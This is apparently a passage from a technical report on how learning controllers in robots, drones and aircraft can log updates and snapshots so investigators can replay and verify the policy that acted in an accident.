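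One of the five learners, AA-INDI, lowers λ when its prediction errors grow, to respond quickly to sudden damage. The λ in its settings file is therefore least reliable around an accident. Another, ET-DHP, updates only when its trigger condition is met. An engineer who uses such learners should log λ at every step, along with each decision to update or not.

Learners that reuse stored experience usually pick examples at random. If each update uses 32 of them, listing their entry numbers takes 128 bytes per update. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided such lists when they trained a language model that outsiders could audit. They fixed the order of all training data in advance, computing it from one starting number, or seed, and the list of data files. An auditor can then rerun any single step on one device, although many machines shared the original work. A controller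 that learns from live sensor readings cannot fix their order in advance, so it has to log the order as it runs.

Donaghy and colleagues also changed how the computer produces random numbers. With an ordinary generator, one missing draw shifts all the later ones. Their generator computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. With this method, a gap in a controller's log would not affect the random numbers after it.

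Learning rate resets are easy to overlook because they are rare. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose content for websites such as MSN and learned from how visitors responded. The learning rate shrank over time, so the service reset it daily for MSN to keep adapting to new stories. The service logged these resets because a replay that missed one would have applied far too small a rate to all the data that followed.

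A skipped update also differs from an update with a gradient of zero. Suppose the optimiser keeps a running average m of past gradients, computes m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, and changes θ by −0.1m. If m is 0.5 and g is zero, m becomes 0.45 and θ still changes by −0.045. If the controller skips the update, m and θ both stay the same. If the log recorded both cases as zero, the replay would get one of them wrong.

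Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, shows how compact a complete record can be. The aim was to remove the influence of chosen examples from a language model by rerunning its training without them, which required an exact replay method. Each group of examples gets a 32-byte entry:

- 8 bytes to check which examples were in the group, and in what order
- 8 bytes for the random seed
- 4 bytes for the learning rate
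- 4 bytes for the number of the update
- 2 bytes for the size of the group
- 2 bytes for flags, one of which marks the end of an update
- 4 bytes to detect damage

A separate file lists the examples in full. For a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the two files came to 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one saved copy of the model and optimiser. Replaying the whole run took 3,192 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original, and reproduced every parameter and the optimiser's state exactly. The file sizes exclude the training text, which X already had on file. A controller has no such archive unless it logs its inputs.

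### Logging gradients instead of inputs

A log can also hold the gradient of each update. The replay then needs only the optimiser, not the inputs or the network's calculations. But each gradient takes up as much space as the weights.

Yao and colleagues' system, LowDiff, avoids this problem by logging compressed gradients, which in their tests kept about 1% of each gradient's elements. Compression doesn't make the replay less accurate, because the learner itself decompresses and applies the same compressed gradients. If a controller learned from full gradients but logged compressed ones, the replay would only be approximate. Logging every update lengthened training by 2.4% to 3.1%. Without compression, writing a batch of gradients took 4.4 to 5.5 times as long as one update, so logging could not have kept up with training.

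LowDiff saves time by writing several gradients at once, and it may add them together first. If it does, an investigator can't recover the policies between those updates. With Adam, one update with the summed gradient also gives a different result from separate updates with each gradient. An engineer who wants a record for investigations can still write gradients in batches but should not add them together.

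For one family of learning methods, a few numbers can replace the whole gradient. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOCheck*, studied zeroth-order learning, which tries out a random change z in both directions and compares the losses L, which measure how badly the model does:

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

θ ← θ − η·g·z

In this method g is a single number, and the computer can regenerate z from a seed. A log entry therefore holds only the seed, g, the learning rate η and the size ε of the trial change, whether the model has a thousand parameters or eight billion. Replaying the updates does not require the training data. In the basic version of the method, the recovered parameters matched those of an uninterrupted run bit for bit, even after three simulated failures. Few controllers learn this way now, but an engineer who needs learning to be reconstructible could reasonably choose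 this method.

### What the learning rates alone can show

Some controllers record their learning rates but not the data behind the updates. Such a record can still limit how far the parameters moved after the last snapshot. Under the plain update rule, one update moves them by η‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared elements. The straight-line distance between start and finish cannot exceed the length of the path, so

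‖θ(t) − θ(snapshot)‖ ≤ Σ η‖g‖

The sum runs over all updates since the snapshot. In the worked example, the gradient sizes are 0.2, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the bound is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, while θ actually moved by 0.17. Someone who knew only the bound could place θ between 0.31 and 0.69, and the command between 3.1 and 6.9.

This calculation uses the sizes of the gradients as well as the learning rates. If the log has only the rates, the investigator needs some other way to bound the gradients, such as a clipping threshold. With a threshold of 1, each of the four updates could have moved θ by up to 0.1, so the bound on the total change grows to 0.4, and the command could lie anywhere between 1 and 9.

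Such a range can rule out some explanations, though it doesn't identify the policy that acted. If the swerve required a command of at least 8, the bound of 0.19 would show that these four updates could not have caused it. If every learning rate since the snapshot was zero, the parameters did not change under this rule, and the snapshot contains the acting policy's parameters.

The bound soon becomes useless when learning is fast. With a threshold of 1, a thousand updates at a rate of 0.1 could move the weights by up to 100. At a rate of 0.00001, the limit is 0.01, which would keep the robot's command within 0.1 of the snapshot's 5.00. For a large network, the investigator would also have to work out how sensitive the command is to the weights.

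With Adam, or with a leakage term like the one in the rocket's gain law, the length of a parameter update is not η‖g‖. The controller can instead log the length of each update, which takes four bytes. Under any update rule, the sum of these lengths bounds how far the parameters have moved since the last snapshot.

### Whether to log more or save more often

Logging 50 four-byte signals at 100 Hz takes up 20 kB a second, or 576 MB in an eight-hour shift. If the controller updates once for each set of readings, a ten-second snapshot interval leaves at most 1,000 updates to replay. Replaying them on the robot's own computer would take ten seconds or less, since the robot kept up with the updates while driving.

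How this compares with saving the parameters after every update depends on the number of parameters. The figures below assume the plain update rule and four-byte parameters.

| Learned parameters | Saving all of them 100 times a second | Logging 50 signals and saving every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gains | 1.2 kB/s | 20 kB/s |
| 10,000 weights | 4 MB/s | 24 kB/s |
| A billion weights | 400 GB/s | 400 MB/s |

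A controller with a few gains should save them at every update. For the 10,000-weight network, the log cuts storage by a factor of more than 160. For the largest network, nearly all the data comes from the snapshots, so it makes sense to take fewer. Taking one an hour would need about 1.1 MB of storage a second, but reconstructing a decision could require replaying up to 360,000 updates.

The comparison changes when the controller uses a camera, because uncompressed 640 by 480 greyscale images taken 100 times a second come to about 31 MB a second, far more data than 10,000 weights take up. If a fixed network first reduces each image to a short list of numbers and only the later layers learn, the log can hold that list instead of the image. To rerun the whole controller on altered images, the investigator then also needs the fixed network.

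Data-centre engineers choose the interval between copies of the state with restarts in mind. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TierCheck* that a full copy restores the state directly, while replaying a chain of updates takes time proportional to its length. Sun and colleagues note that the best interval between copies then follows the Young–Daly rule. In its simplest form, the interval is √(2CM), where C is the time lost to one copy and M is the average time between failures. If a copy takes 0.01 seconds and a failure occurs every eight hours, the rule gives 24 seconds.

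Lost log entries are a stronger reason for frequent snapshots than replay speed, because an investigator can wait longer for a replay than a data centre can. Without its second entry, the worked example would end at a command of 4.30. Any missing entry makes all the parameters recomputed after it doubtful until the next snapshot, so the interval between snapshots should be no longer than the period of learning that the investigator can accept losing. Numbering the entries at least lets the investigator see that one is missing.

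A second computer can also replay the updates while the machine is still running. Sun and colleagues had a CPU apply each logged update to its own copy of the model while the GPU continued training. After a simulated crash at update 16,000, recovery was on average 586 times faster than replaying the whole log. A ground station could do the same for a robot if the radio link can carry 20 kB a second. It would have to archive the log as well as its current copy of the model.

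### Rewards that arrive late

Some controllers learn from a reward that comes well after the decision. The inspection robot might learn whether a route was good only when it reaches the end, several minutes and many decisions later. The parameters change when the reward arrives, so a log that stored each reward only next to its decision would show the update too early. Each entry needs the times of the decision, the reward and the update.

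Microsoft's Decision Service gave every decision a key. It immediately logged the situation, the chosen action and the probability of that action, and used the key to add the reward later. It waited for a fixed time and, if no reward arrived, entered a default such as zero. A log should distinguish this default from a real reward of zero. Both have the same effect on the parameters, but the default may be due to a broken sensor or a lost message.

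*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook that also discusses the Decision Service, warns that rewards may get lost or be matched to the wrong decision. If the learner used a wrong reward, the log has to keep it, because the acting policy learned from it. Any later correction should go in a separate record. The Decision Service's developers had seen a similar problem with inputs in systems that stored only a reference to a database entry, which another program then changed before the learner read it.

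Sometimes the true reward comes too late to learn from. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) discusses this for push notifications, where designers must choose a faster substitute, called a proxy reward. The log must record which proxy the learner used and its value at the time. The true outcome helps judge whether the proxy was a good choice, but a replay that used it instead of the proxy would produce a policy that never existed.

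### Learning on a server or from many machines

When a server does the learning, the record of which version was active is on the machine, while the record of how that version was produced is on the server. The Decision Service connected the two by giving every stored policy a unique ID and recording that ID with each decision. It also recorded the order in which the learner processed the data, because messages could reach the learner out of order. An investigator who replayed them in order of decision time could get different parameters from the ones the learner produced.

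After a crash, the learner in Microsoft's service loaded its last saved model and replayed the messages that followed. The queue kept messages for at most seven days, so a system that relied on it alone would lose the evidence after a week. Microsoft also copied the matched data to longer-term storage. Microsoft's engineers designed the service to be fully reproducible with a single learner and had not yet evaluated it with several learners working in parallel.

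Pooled learning requires more logging, because one machine's log covers only a small part of what shaped its policy. Suppose four robots send a server gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.1. Their average is 0.5. If the last message arrives too late and the server leaves it out, the average is 0.3. The server therefore has to log either which contributions it used and how it weighted them, or the combined gradient, as LowDiff does. The combined gradient is enough to recompute the policy, but an investigator who wants to know whether one faulty robot distorted the others' policies needs the separate contributions.

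If new versions appear only every few hours, the operator can archive them all and avoid replay. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor updates its AI programming model using billions of tokens, or word fragments, from user interactions. Cursor tests each candidate before release, and the cycle takes about five hours. Replay would require storing all that data, while archiving a day's releases requires storing only about five files. The archive should also include any failed candidate that later training continued from, even though it was never released.

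### Replay tools for drones

Drone developers already use replay for a simpler purpose. ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, and its *Testing with Replay* explains how to run a flight log through the autopilot's state estimator. The estimator is an extended Kalman filter, which combines sensor readings into estimates of quantities such as position and speed. Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so the tool has to process the readings in sequence. It recomputes this internal state, but not the parameters of a learning controller.

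Replay works only if LOG_REPLAY was set to 1 when the autopilot wrote the log, so the operator has to set it before the flight. ArduPilot also recommends setting LOG_DISARMED to 1 to record as much information as possible. The replay software must use the same log format as the software that flew, so an investigator who plans to use Replay should secure the exact source code of the flight software along with the log.

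The tool writes the original and recomputed estimates into one file so that an engineer can plot them together. Another program, check_replay.py, compares them message by message. In the documentation's example, it processed 30,166 messages and found no errors. Developers mainly use this comparison to confirm that a code change does not alter the estimates. An investigator can instead run the original code to test whether the log is complete enough to reproduce the flight. The tool also lets the investigator change a setting and see how the estimates would have differed, but this makes sense only after the log has passed that test.

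PX4, another open-source autopilot, has a similar tool. According to PX4's *System-wide Replay*, the tool reports every dropout in the log, because missing data makes the replay worse. It also accepts a list of parameter changes, each with the time in seconds when it should take effect. A replay tool for learning controllers would need the same feature for learning rates.

### History stores for self-adaptive systems

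Researchers on self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own behaviour while running, have built databases that an investigator can query after a run. *Event-driven temporal models for explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2021) presents one called ETeMoX. It stores the system's state at each step as a new version in a graph database, which represents things and the links between them. For each decision, it records the situation, the available actions, the value the learner expected from each, the chosen action and the reward.

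They tested it on a simulation of two flying mobile-phone masts, which learned where to hover to connect as many of 1,050 users as possible. Ten training episodes of 2,000 steps produced 40,000 versions. The full history took 126 to 162 MB, depending on which of three learning algorithms the masts used. A history of every tenth step took 15 to 24 MB, and a history of every 500th step took less than 1 MB.

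When the history kept only every tenth or hundredth step, the average rewards per episode did not differ significantly from those in the full history, but they did when it kept only every 500th. The test compared averages over only ten episodes, so it could easily have missed small differences. More importantly for an investigation, even a history of every tenth step leaves out nine updates in ten. It may show fairly well how performance developed, but investigators could not use it for a replay.

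The full history comes closer to an update log for two of the three algorithms, which keep their learned values in a table. One of them, Q-learning, changes one value at a time by the rule

Q ← Q + α(r + γ·max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward, max Q′ is the highest value in the next situation, α is the learning rate and γ sets the weight of future rewards. An investigator who also had the starting table, α and γ could in principle recompute the table from the stored situations, actions and rewards. The third algorithm uses neural networks. ETeMoX stores their output values but not their weights or the examples used in each update, so an investigator could not recompute their policies from the stored data.

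A history store is better suited to finding moments that need a closer look. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues searched for steps where a mast explored by choosing an action other than the one it rated highest. They found 562 among the 40,000 versions for Q-learning. They also searched for cases where a user switched from one mast to the other within three steps. The neural-network version had 82,176 of these, compared with 1,784 for Q-learning and 590 for the remaining algorithm, which pointed the developers to poor coordination between the masts. That search took more than two hours for the neural-network version, while a simpler query about average rewards took about 42 seconds.

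## Making the recomputed parameters match the originals

A replay from a complete log can still end at slightly different parameters. Computers round almost every result they calculate, and a second run may round differently. The difference would be too small to notice for the robot with one parameter, but in a large network that learns for hours, it can grow until the replayed policy makes different decisions from the original.

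### Where the differences come from

Many controllers use single precision, a 32-bit number format that keeps about seven significant digits. Near 10⁸, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.1 to −10⁸ gives −10⁸ again. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 0.1 = 0.1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 0.1) = 0

Each element of a gradient is usually a sum of many products, so its last digits depend on the order of the additions. A single processor core that adds the products from first to last uses the same order every time. Most large networks learn on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of calculating units and then combine the partial sums. The split depends on the chip model and the amount of data.

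Some GPU routines add each partial sum to the total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on which unit finishes first, so even two runs on the same GPU can differ. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that these "atomic" additions are common in one of the gradient calculations for language models. They are rarer when a network has finished training and only computes outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that NVIDIA GPUs repeated these output computations exactly unless the software used atomic operations.

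An investigator who batches inputs to save time can also introduce a difference. A controller usually processes one input at a time, while a replay could process 64 together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested the effect of batch size by computing one row of a matrix product alone and then in larger batches. With NVIDIA's standard library, the row differed from the single-row result at eleven of the twelve batch sizes. A replay should therefore use the controller's own batch sizes.

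The same calculation can also give different results on different chips. Donaghy and colleagues list several differences they had to remove before outsiders could audit their language model on other hardware. Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. ARM chips, common in embedded controllers, also differ in how many values they add at once, and the software often picks a routine to suit the chip when it runs (*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, 2026).

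Software libraries guarantee identical results only under narrow conditions. Intel's mathematics library oneMKL repeats its results exactly only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of parallel threads stay the same. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a neural network library, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform (*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, 2026). In *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026), sessions on two GPUs of the same type matched bit for bit until, in one case, a software installation replaced a library with an older version. The output looked normal, and only a byte-by-byte comparison revealed the change. An investigator therefore needs the original libraries and compiled program as well as the source code.

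### Races between learning and acting

A controller that learns and acts in parallel can also issue a command that no complete set of parameters would produce. Suppose the robot's command is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both inputs are 10. An update changes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), so the command should be 10 before and after it. If the acting program reads the weights when the learner has changed w₁ but not yet w₂, it gets 0.9 and 0.5 and commands 14, which even a perfect replay of the updates would not reproduce.

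The designer can prevent this by having the learner write the new weights to a second area of memory. The controller then switches to that area between two control steps.

The acting and learning programs may also compute different results from identical weights. Rhyner and colleagues describe this problem in reinforcement learning for language models, where one program generates text and another recalculates the probability of each word fragment for the update. The two often use different routines, so the learner works with slightly wrong probabilities. The same could happen when a drone acts on its own chip but learns on a ground station. The log should then contain the probability that the learner used. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large language model, avoids the mismatch with routines that give identical results in training and in use.

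### How a small difference grows or shrinks

In the worked replay, the robot learned by θ ← θ − η·e·φ, with e = θφ − y. Substituting the error into the rule gives

θ ← (1 − ηφ²)·θ + ηφy

If two replays use the same measurements but start from slightly different values of θ, each update multiplies the difference in θ by c = 1 − ηφ². For the four updates in the example, c was 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.775, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ in the snapshot would shrink to about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

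An update rule that brings nearby starting points together in this way is called contracting. The rocket's original gain law is also contracting, as long as the replay uses the recorded error and oscillation signals. Its leakage term alone halves any difference about every 14 seconds.

This guarantee doesn't hold for networks with hidden layers. Where the error curves downwards, as at the top of a hill, an update increases the difference between two nearby sets of weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.1, for example, c is 1.01, so the difference grows by 1% per update. A difference of 10⁻⁷ then becomes about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ after 100 updates and 2.1 × 10⁻³ after 1,000.

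Each update can also add a new rounding difference. If every update adds ε, the total after n updates is at most

ε(cⁿ − 1) / (c − 1)

The table uses ε = 10⁻⁷. Its last two columns assume the worst case, in which all the new differences point the same way.

| Factor c per update | One difference, after 100 updates | One difference, after 1,000 | New difference every update, after 100 | New difference every update, after 1,000 |
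|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

Solving the formula for n gives the largest number of updates between snapshots that keeps the difference below a tolerance δ:

n = ln(1 + δ(c − 1)/ε) / ln c

Suppose an investigator wants the robot's command to be accurate to 0.01. With an input of 10, θ must then be accurate to 0.001. If c is 1.01, the controller can make 463 updates between snapshots, or about nine seconds of learning at 50 updates a second, so the ten-second interval in earlier examples would be slightly too long. A tolerance ten times as wide would raise the limit only to 694 updates, because the difference grows exponentially. If c is 0.99, the difference never exceeds 10⁻⁵, so rounding doesn't limit the interval.

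A contracting rule also reduces the error caused by a lost log entry. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) uses a similar sum, with c no greater than 1, to bound the influence of one training example on the final parameters. In the worked replay, the second update changed θ by 0.1. If its entry is missing, the two later updates shrink the resulting error to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.775, or about 0.07. A replay from measurements would then end at a command of 4.00, which is closer to the correct 3.30 than the 4.30 from a replay from logged errors.

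Replays from logged errors do worse here because they add the same changes whatever θ is, so c is exactly 1. This is an advantage for a network whose differences would otherwise grow. If the log holds full gradients and the network uses the plain update rule, a replay cannot amplify an early difference, but storing full gradients makes the log much larger.

An engineer can estimate c before the controller goes into service by starting two replays from copies that differ very slightly and measuring how far apart they end up.

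### How unstable learning is in practice

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed how much a tiny difference can matter. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then repeated the training with one weight changed by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%, although both finished at about 90%.

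They then trained 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost the same as the 10.7% for networks with entirely different random starting weights. Similar overall performance is therefore weak evidence that a replay has recovered the right policy, because the two policies may differ on the decision under investigation.

Networks without a hidden layer, by contrast, stayed almost identical throughout training after a one-bit change and made the same prediction on every test image. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

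Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when during training a small change matters most. They copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the very start reliably led to a different solution. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of the training. After half the training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the original random weights, had a noticeable effect.

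The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially throughout training, so assuming a constant 1% growth per update is useful over a short interval but not over many thousands of updates. Networks that had already learned one task were generally far more stable when learning another, although longer prior training made some language models less stable.

### Replaying within a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a record that a model's owner could use to prove they trained it. The owner saves the weights every k updates and records the settings and data used for each update. A verifier loads one saved set, repeats the k updates, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the next saved set. To save time, the verifier checks only the intervals in which the weights changed most.

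One experiment measured how closely a second training run could follow the first, using an image network trained for 78,000 updates. The error was expressed as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained networks. Replaying one update at a time from the saved weights gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole training without using the intermediate saved weights gave an error of 0.955, even though the starting weights and data order were the same.

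PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error over the whole run to 0.569, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with a larger network. Saving the weights about every 390 updates worked better than using deterministic operations alone. The learning rate made little difference until Jia and colleagues raised it to 1, when the error increased sharply. Recomputed parameters may therefore be less accurate for controllers that learn very fast after damage.

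A tolerance can also let forged records pass. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, produced false records that passed the check and took much less work than real training. They argued that nobody can set the tolerance optimally without a better model of how rounding noise affects learning. An operator who wanted to hide a policy could exploit the same weakness, so an investigator should not rely on a tolerance check alone if the operator controlled the log.

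*TAO* (2025) describes a newer system that sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation instead of one for the final result. It combines theoretical limits on rounding error with errors measured on real hardware. When two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation. This leaves less room for a false result, but the verifier needs to know every operation in the network.

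### Making the replay exact

Exact replay is already practical on unchanged hardware and software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an earlier record-and-replay method that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. X replayed a language model exactly on a single GPU, with fixed software versions and automatic selection of routines turned off. X did not test the method on several GPUs that share the learning.

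When only one operation makes the recomputed parameters differ from the originals, replacing it can add little training time. For a medical network described in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), this added about 1%, compared with 20% to 30% for PyTorch's general deterministic setting. Repeated runs on the same hardware then produced parameters with identical hashes.

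Matching results across different chips is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the original GPU calculate in 64 bits and round each layer's output to 32 bits. Most differences between chips affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes them. But if one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which enlarges the difference. The original GPU therefore logged which way it rounded whenever another chip might round the other way. The second GPU copied that choice when its own result was close to the same boundary.

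They tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The final weights matched exactly for every pair of GPUs. On average, the second GPU had to correct only about 25 values per update for the image network and 21 for the language model. The logs were far larger than those corrections required, at about 96 MB and 20 MB per update after compression, because there was no way to predict on the first GPU which values would need correcting. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

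Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition on every type of chip, so they needed no such log. They published a hash for each update and a full copy of the model every 100 updates. Their training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an optimised PyTorch version, not counting the time needed for the hashes.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method that needs less computation for models that use 4-bit numbers. These numbers are so short that a 32-bit total can often hold their exact sum, which is the same whatever the order of addition. Their method, CertiSum, checks whether each total is exact and recalculates the others exactly. Over 200 updates of a language model with eight billion weights, an AMD GPU and an NVIDIA GPU produced identical parameters and optimiser states.

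| Method | Where results match exactly | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one operation (*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning*) | Same hardware | About 1% more |
| Logging rounding choices (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20% to 40% more for training, 30% to 70% more for replay |
| Checking for exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12% to 61% more with large inputs |
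| Fixing the order of all additions (Donaghy and colleagues) | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

### What carries over to a small controller

These experiments used image, medical and language models that learned offline, mostly on GPUs. By contrast, a small controller that runs on one processor core normally does its additions in a fixed order, so the same compiled program on the same type of chip should repeat them exactly with almost no overhead. If an investigator recompiles the program for a desktop computer, it may round differently. The manufacturer should therefore keep a spare controller of each type, or at least an emulator that it has tested against the real chip.

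The instability results apply to some controllers more than others. A controller that adapts only a few gains, or only the last layer of a network, is closer to Summers and Dinneen's stable networks without a hidden layer. A pretrained network that keeps learning in operation is closer to the more stable networks that Kwok and colleagues trained on a second task. But a controller that has to relearn within seconds after damage may use a much higher learning rate, and none of these studies tested that case.

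Small errors also matter less when replaying a log than when running a new simulation. Replay uses the recorded inputs, so a small error in one command cannot change the next sensor readings. In a simulation, the same error would send the robot along a slightly different path, and it would then receive different readings and learn from them.

Some of the methods for exact replay suit small controllers well. If a controller rounded 200 intermediate values per update, Srivastava and colleagues' log would need about 40 bytes per update, or 4 kB a second at 100 updates a second. However, their method needs 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on the many small processors that have no hardware for it. Another option is to use integers, because adding them involves no rounding. With weights and inputs stored as 8-bit integers, an ARM chip gives the same output whichever routine the software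 picks. This makes the controller's outputs reproducible, but its learning updates often still need more precise numbers.

### Choosing between exact and approximate replay

Bit-exact replay gives the clearest result. If the parameters replayed from one snapshot have the same hash as the next snapshot, the investigator has the right parameters for every update in between, except in the very unlikely case that two errors cancel out. If the controller logged a hash after every update, the investigator can find the first mismatch by repeatedly halving the interval, as Srivastava and colleagues do, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 updates. But the investigator can't tell from mismatched hashes whether the parameters differ by one bit or completely, and so still needs the full snapshot. The operator also has to preserve the exact software and suitable hardware, perhaps for decades.

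Replay within a tolerance works on ordinary computers and does not slow the controller. It needs full copies of the parameters, because hashes cannot show whether two results are close, and it needs more frequent snapshots if differences grow. The engineer should set the tolerance before any accident, by replaying normal operation on several machines and recording the largest difference. The tolerance should apply to commands as well as parameters.

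A tolerance can also leave the main question unanswered. Suppose the robot stops when its obstacle score exceeds 0.7, and the replay gives 0.7001 with a tolerance of 0.001. The investigator cannot tell from the replay whether the original score was above the threshold. Bit-exact replay is worth moderate effort for a controller that makes such yes-or-no decisions. A tolerance is usually enough for a controller that adjusts a few gains under a contracting rule, and saving the gains at every update avoids the problem.

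## Stopping learning and rolling back without losing evidence

In the minutes after an accident, an operator or automatic program trying to make the machine safe can destroy good snapshots and logs. Restarting the controller, restoring an older version, or letting a damaged machine relearn can overwrite the acting policy.

### The order of operations

A trigger is an event which suggests that something has gone wrong, such as an impact or a request from the operator. After a trigger, the controller or its operator should:

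1. Copy the current parameters, internal state and other snapshot contents to separate memory.
2. Seal the copy with a cryptographic hash and send the hash to someone else.
3. Protect the earlier snapshots and the update log from deletion.
4. Freeze the controller, or redirect its updates to a second set of parameters that does not control the machine.
5. Switch to a version that engineers have tested.
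6. Record the switch, with its time, its reason and the identity of both versions.

Copying the inspection robot's 10,000 weights takes 0.04 milliseconds at 1 GB/s, and hashing them takes another 0.4 milliseconds at 100 MB/s, so both steps fit easily into the 20 milliseconds between two updates. Copying a 2 GB network takes seconds, so its learning has to pause during the copy.

An emergency stop should not wait for data to be copied. The robot can stop its tracks while its computer is still copying. A baseline controller can also take over within one control step if it has its own area of memory, because the switch then changes only which controller's commands reach the motors. The order matters for steps that change or delete stored data. The law may also limit what an operator can change after an incident.

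NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter that flew with a learning controller in the 2000s, offers a partial model for the last step. Larson, Burken and colleagues' *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* describes a log file that recorded mode changes and their times. In the paper's sample, only the entry for the system's engagement gives a reason. The research computer stored the neural network's signals separately and only while the network was engaged, so that recording ended when the network disengaged, which is the change an investigator would want to examine.

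### What other orders destroy

The easiest way to lose the acting policy is to roll back before saving it. In the worked replay, a technician who loads the snapshot into the same memory overwrites the acting parameter, 0.330, with 0.500. Without a complete update log, nobody can then show that the robot ever had a different value.

A rollback that restores the weights but leaves newer input averages or filter values in place can also create a policy that never existed. The tested version therefore has to be saved as a complete snapshot, including its software.

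If a robot crashes but its computer still has power, the computer may keep saving copies until it has overwritten any unlocked buffer. If the memory card fills up, the computer may then start deleting the oldest permanent snapshots to make room.

Learning from damaged sensors can erase a policy even faster. Suppose the collision leaves the robot's sensor stuck at zero while the input φ is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 0.9. After one second (50 updates), θ has fallen from 0.330 to 0.0017.

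Some controllers start learning because something has gone wrong. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, describe robots that predict what their sensors will measure next. When the prediction error or the reward error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts retraining. It also excludes all data from before the event from its stored experience, since that data may no longer describe the machine. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) uses a similar threshold for an aircraft with a stuck rudder. In both designs, the program should make its copy after the threshold is crossed but before the first update.

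Automatic updates can erase evidence across a whole fleet. If the inspection robots all run the same release, the undamaged ones hold spare copies of it until the server installs the next one overnight. The operator should pause that installation and archive the current release. If the current release is dangerous, archiving it first delays its replacement only briefly. The operator should also keep the crashed robot's later data out of shared learning, or a broken sensor on one robot may change the policy of all the others.

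### Choosing a trigger

No single trigger catches every accident, and each one also reacts to harmless events.

| Trigger | What it can miss | What can set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A gentle swerve or a near miss | Kerbs and rough ground |
| Fixed limit on motion | A fault that stays below the limit | Hard but normal manoeuvres |
| Unusual prediction error | A change in one sensor, hidden by averaging | Random noise over many checks |
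| Unusual parameter movement | Bad behaviour that causes little learning | Test manoeuvres and normal adaptation |
| Operator request | Anything nobody notices in time | Misunderstandings |

The NF-15B's engineers found both kinds of weakness in simulation. The aircraft's neural network added corrections to its conventional control laws, and a monitor switched the network off if the aircraft exceeded fixed limits. The engineers made the network suddenly command full deflection of the control surfaces. In pitch, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor left the network on, although the engineers judged the response unacceptable.

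They added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. If the commands kept pushing in one direction, the limiter capped their rate of change and stopped the network's learning. If this lasted 0.1 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. The peak fell to about 2.3 g.

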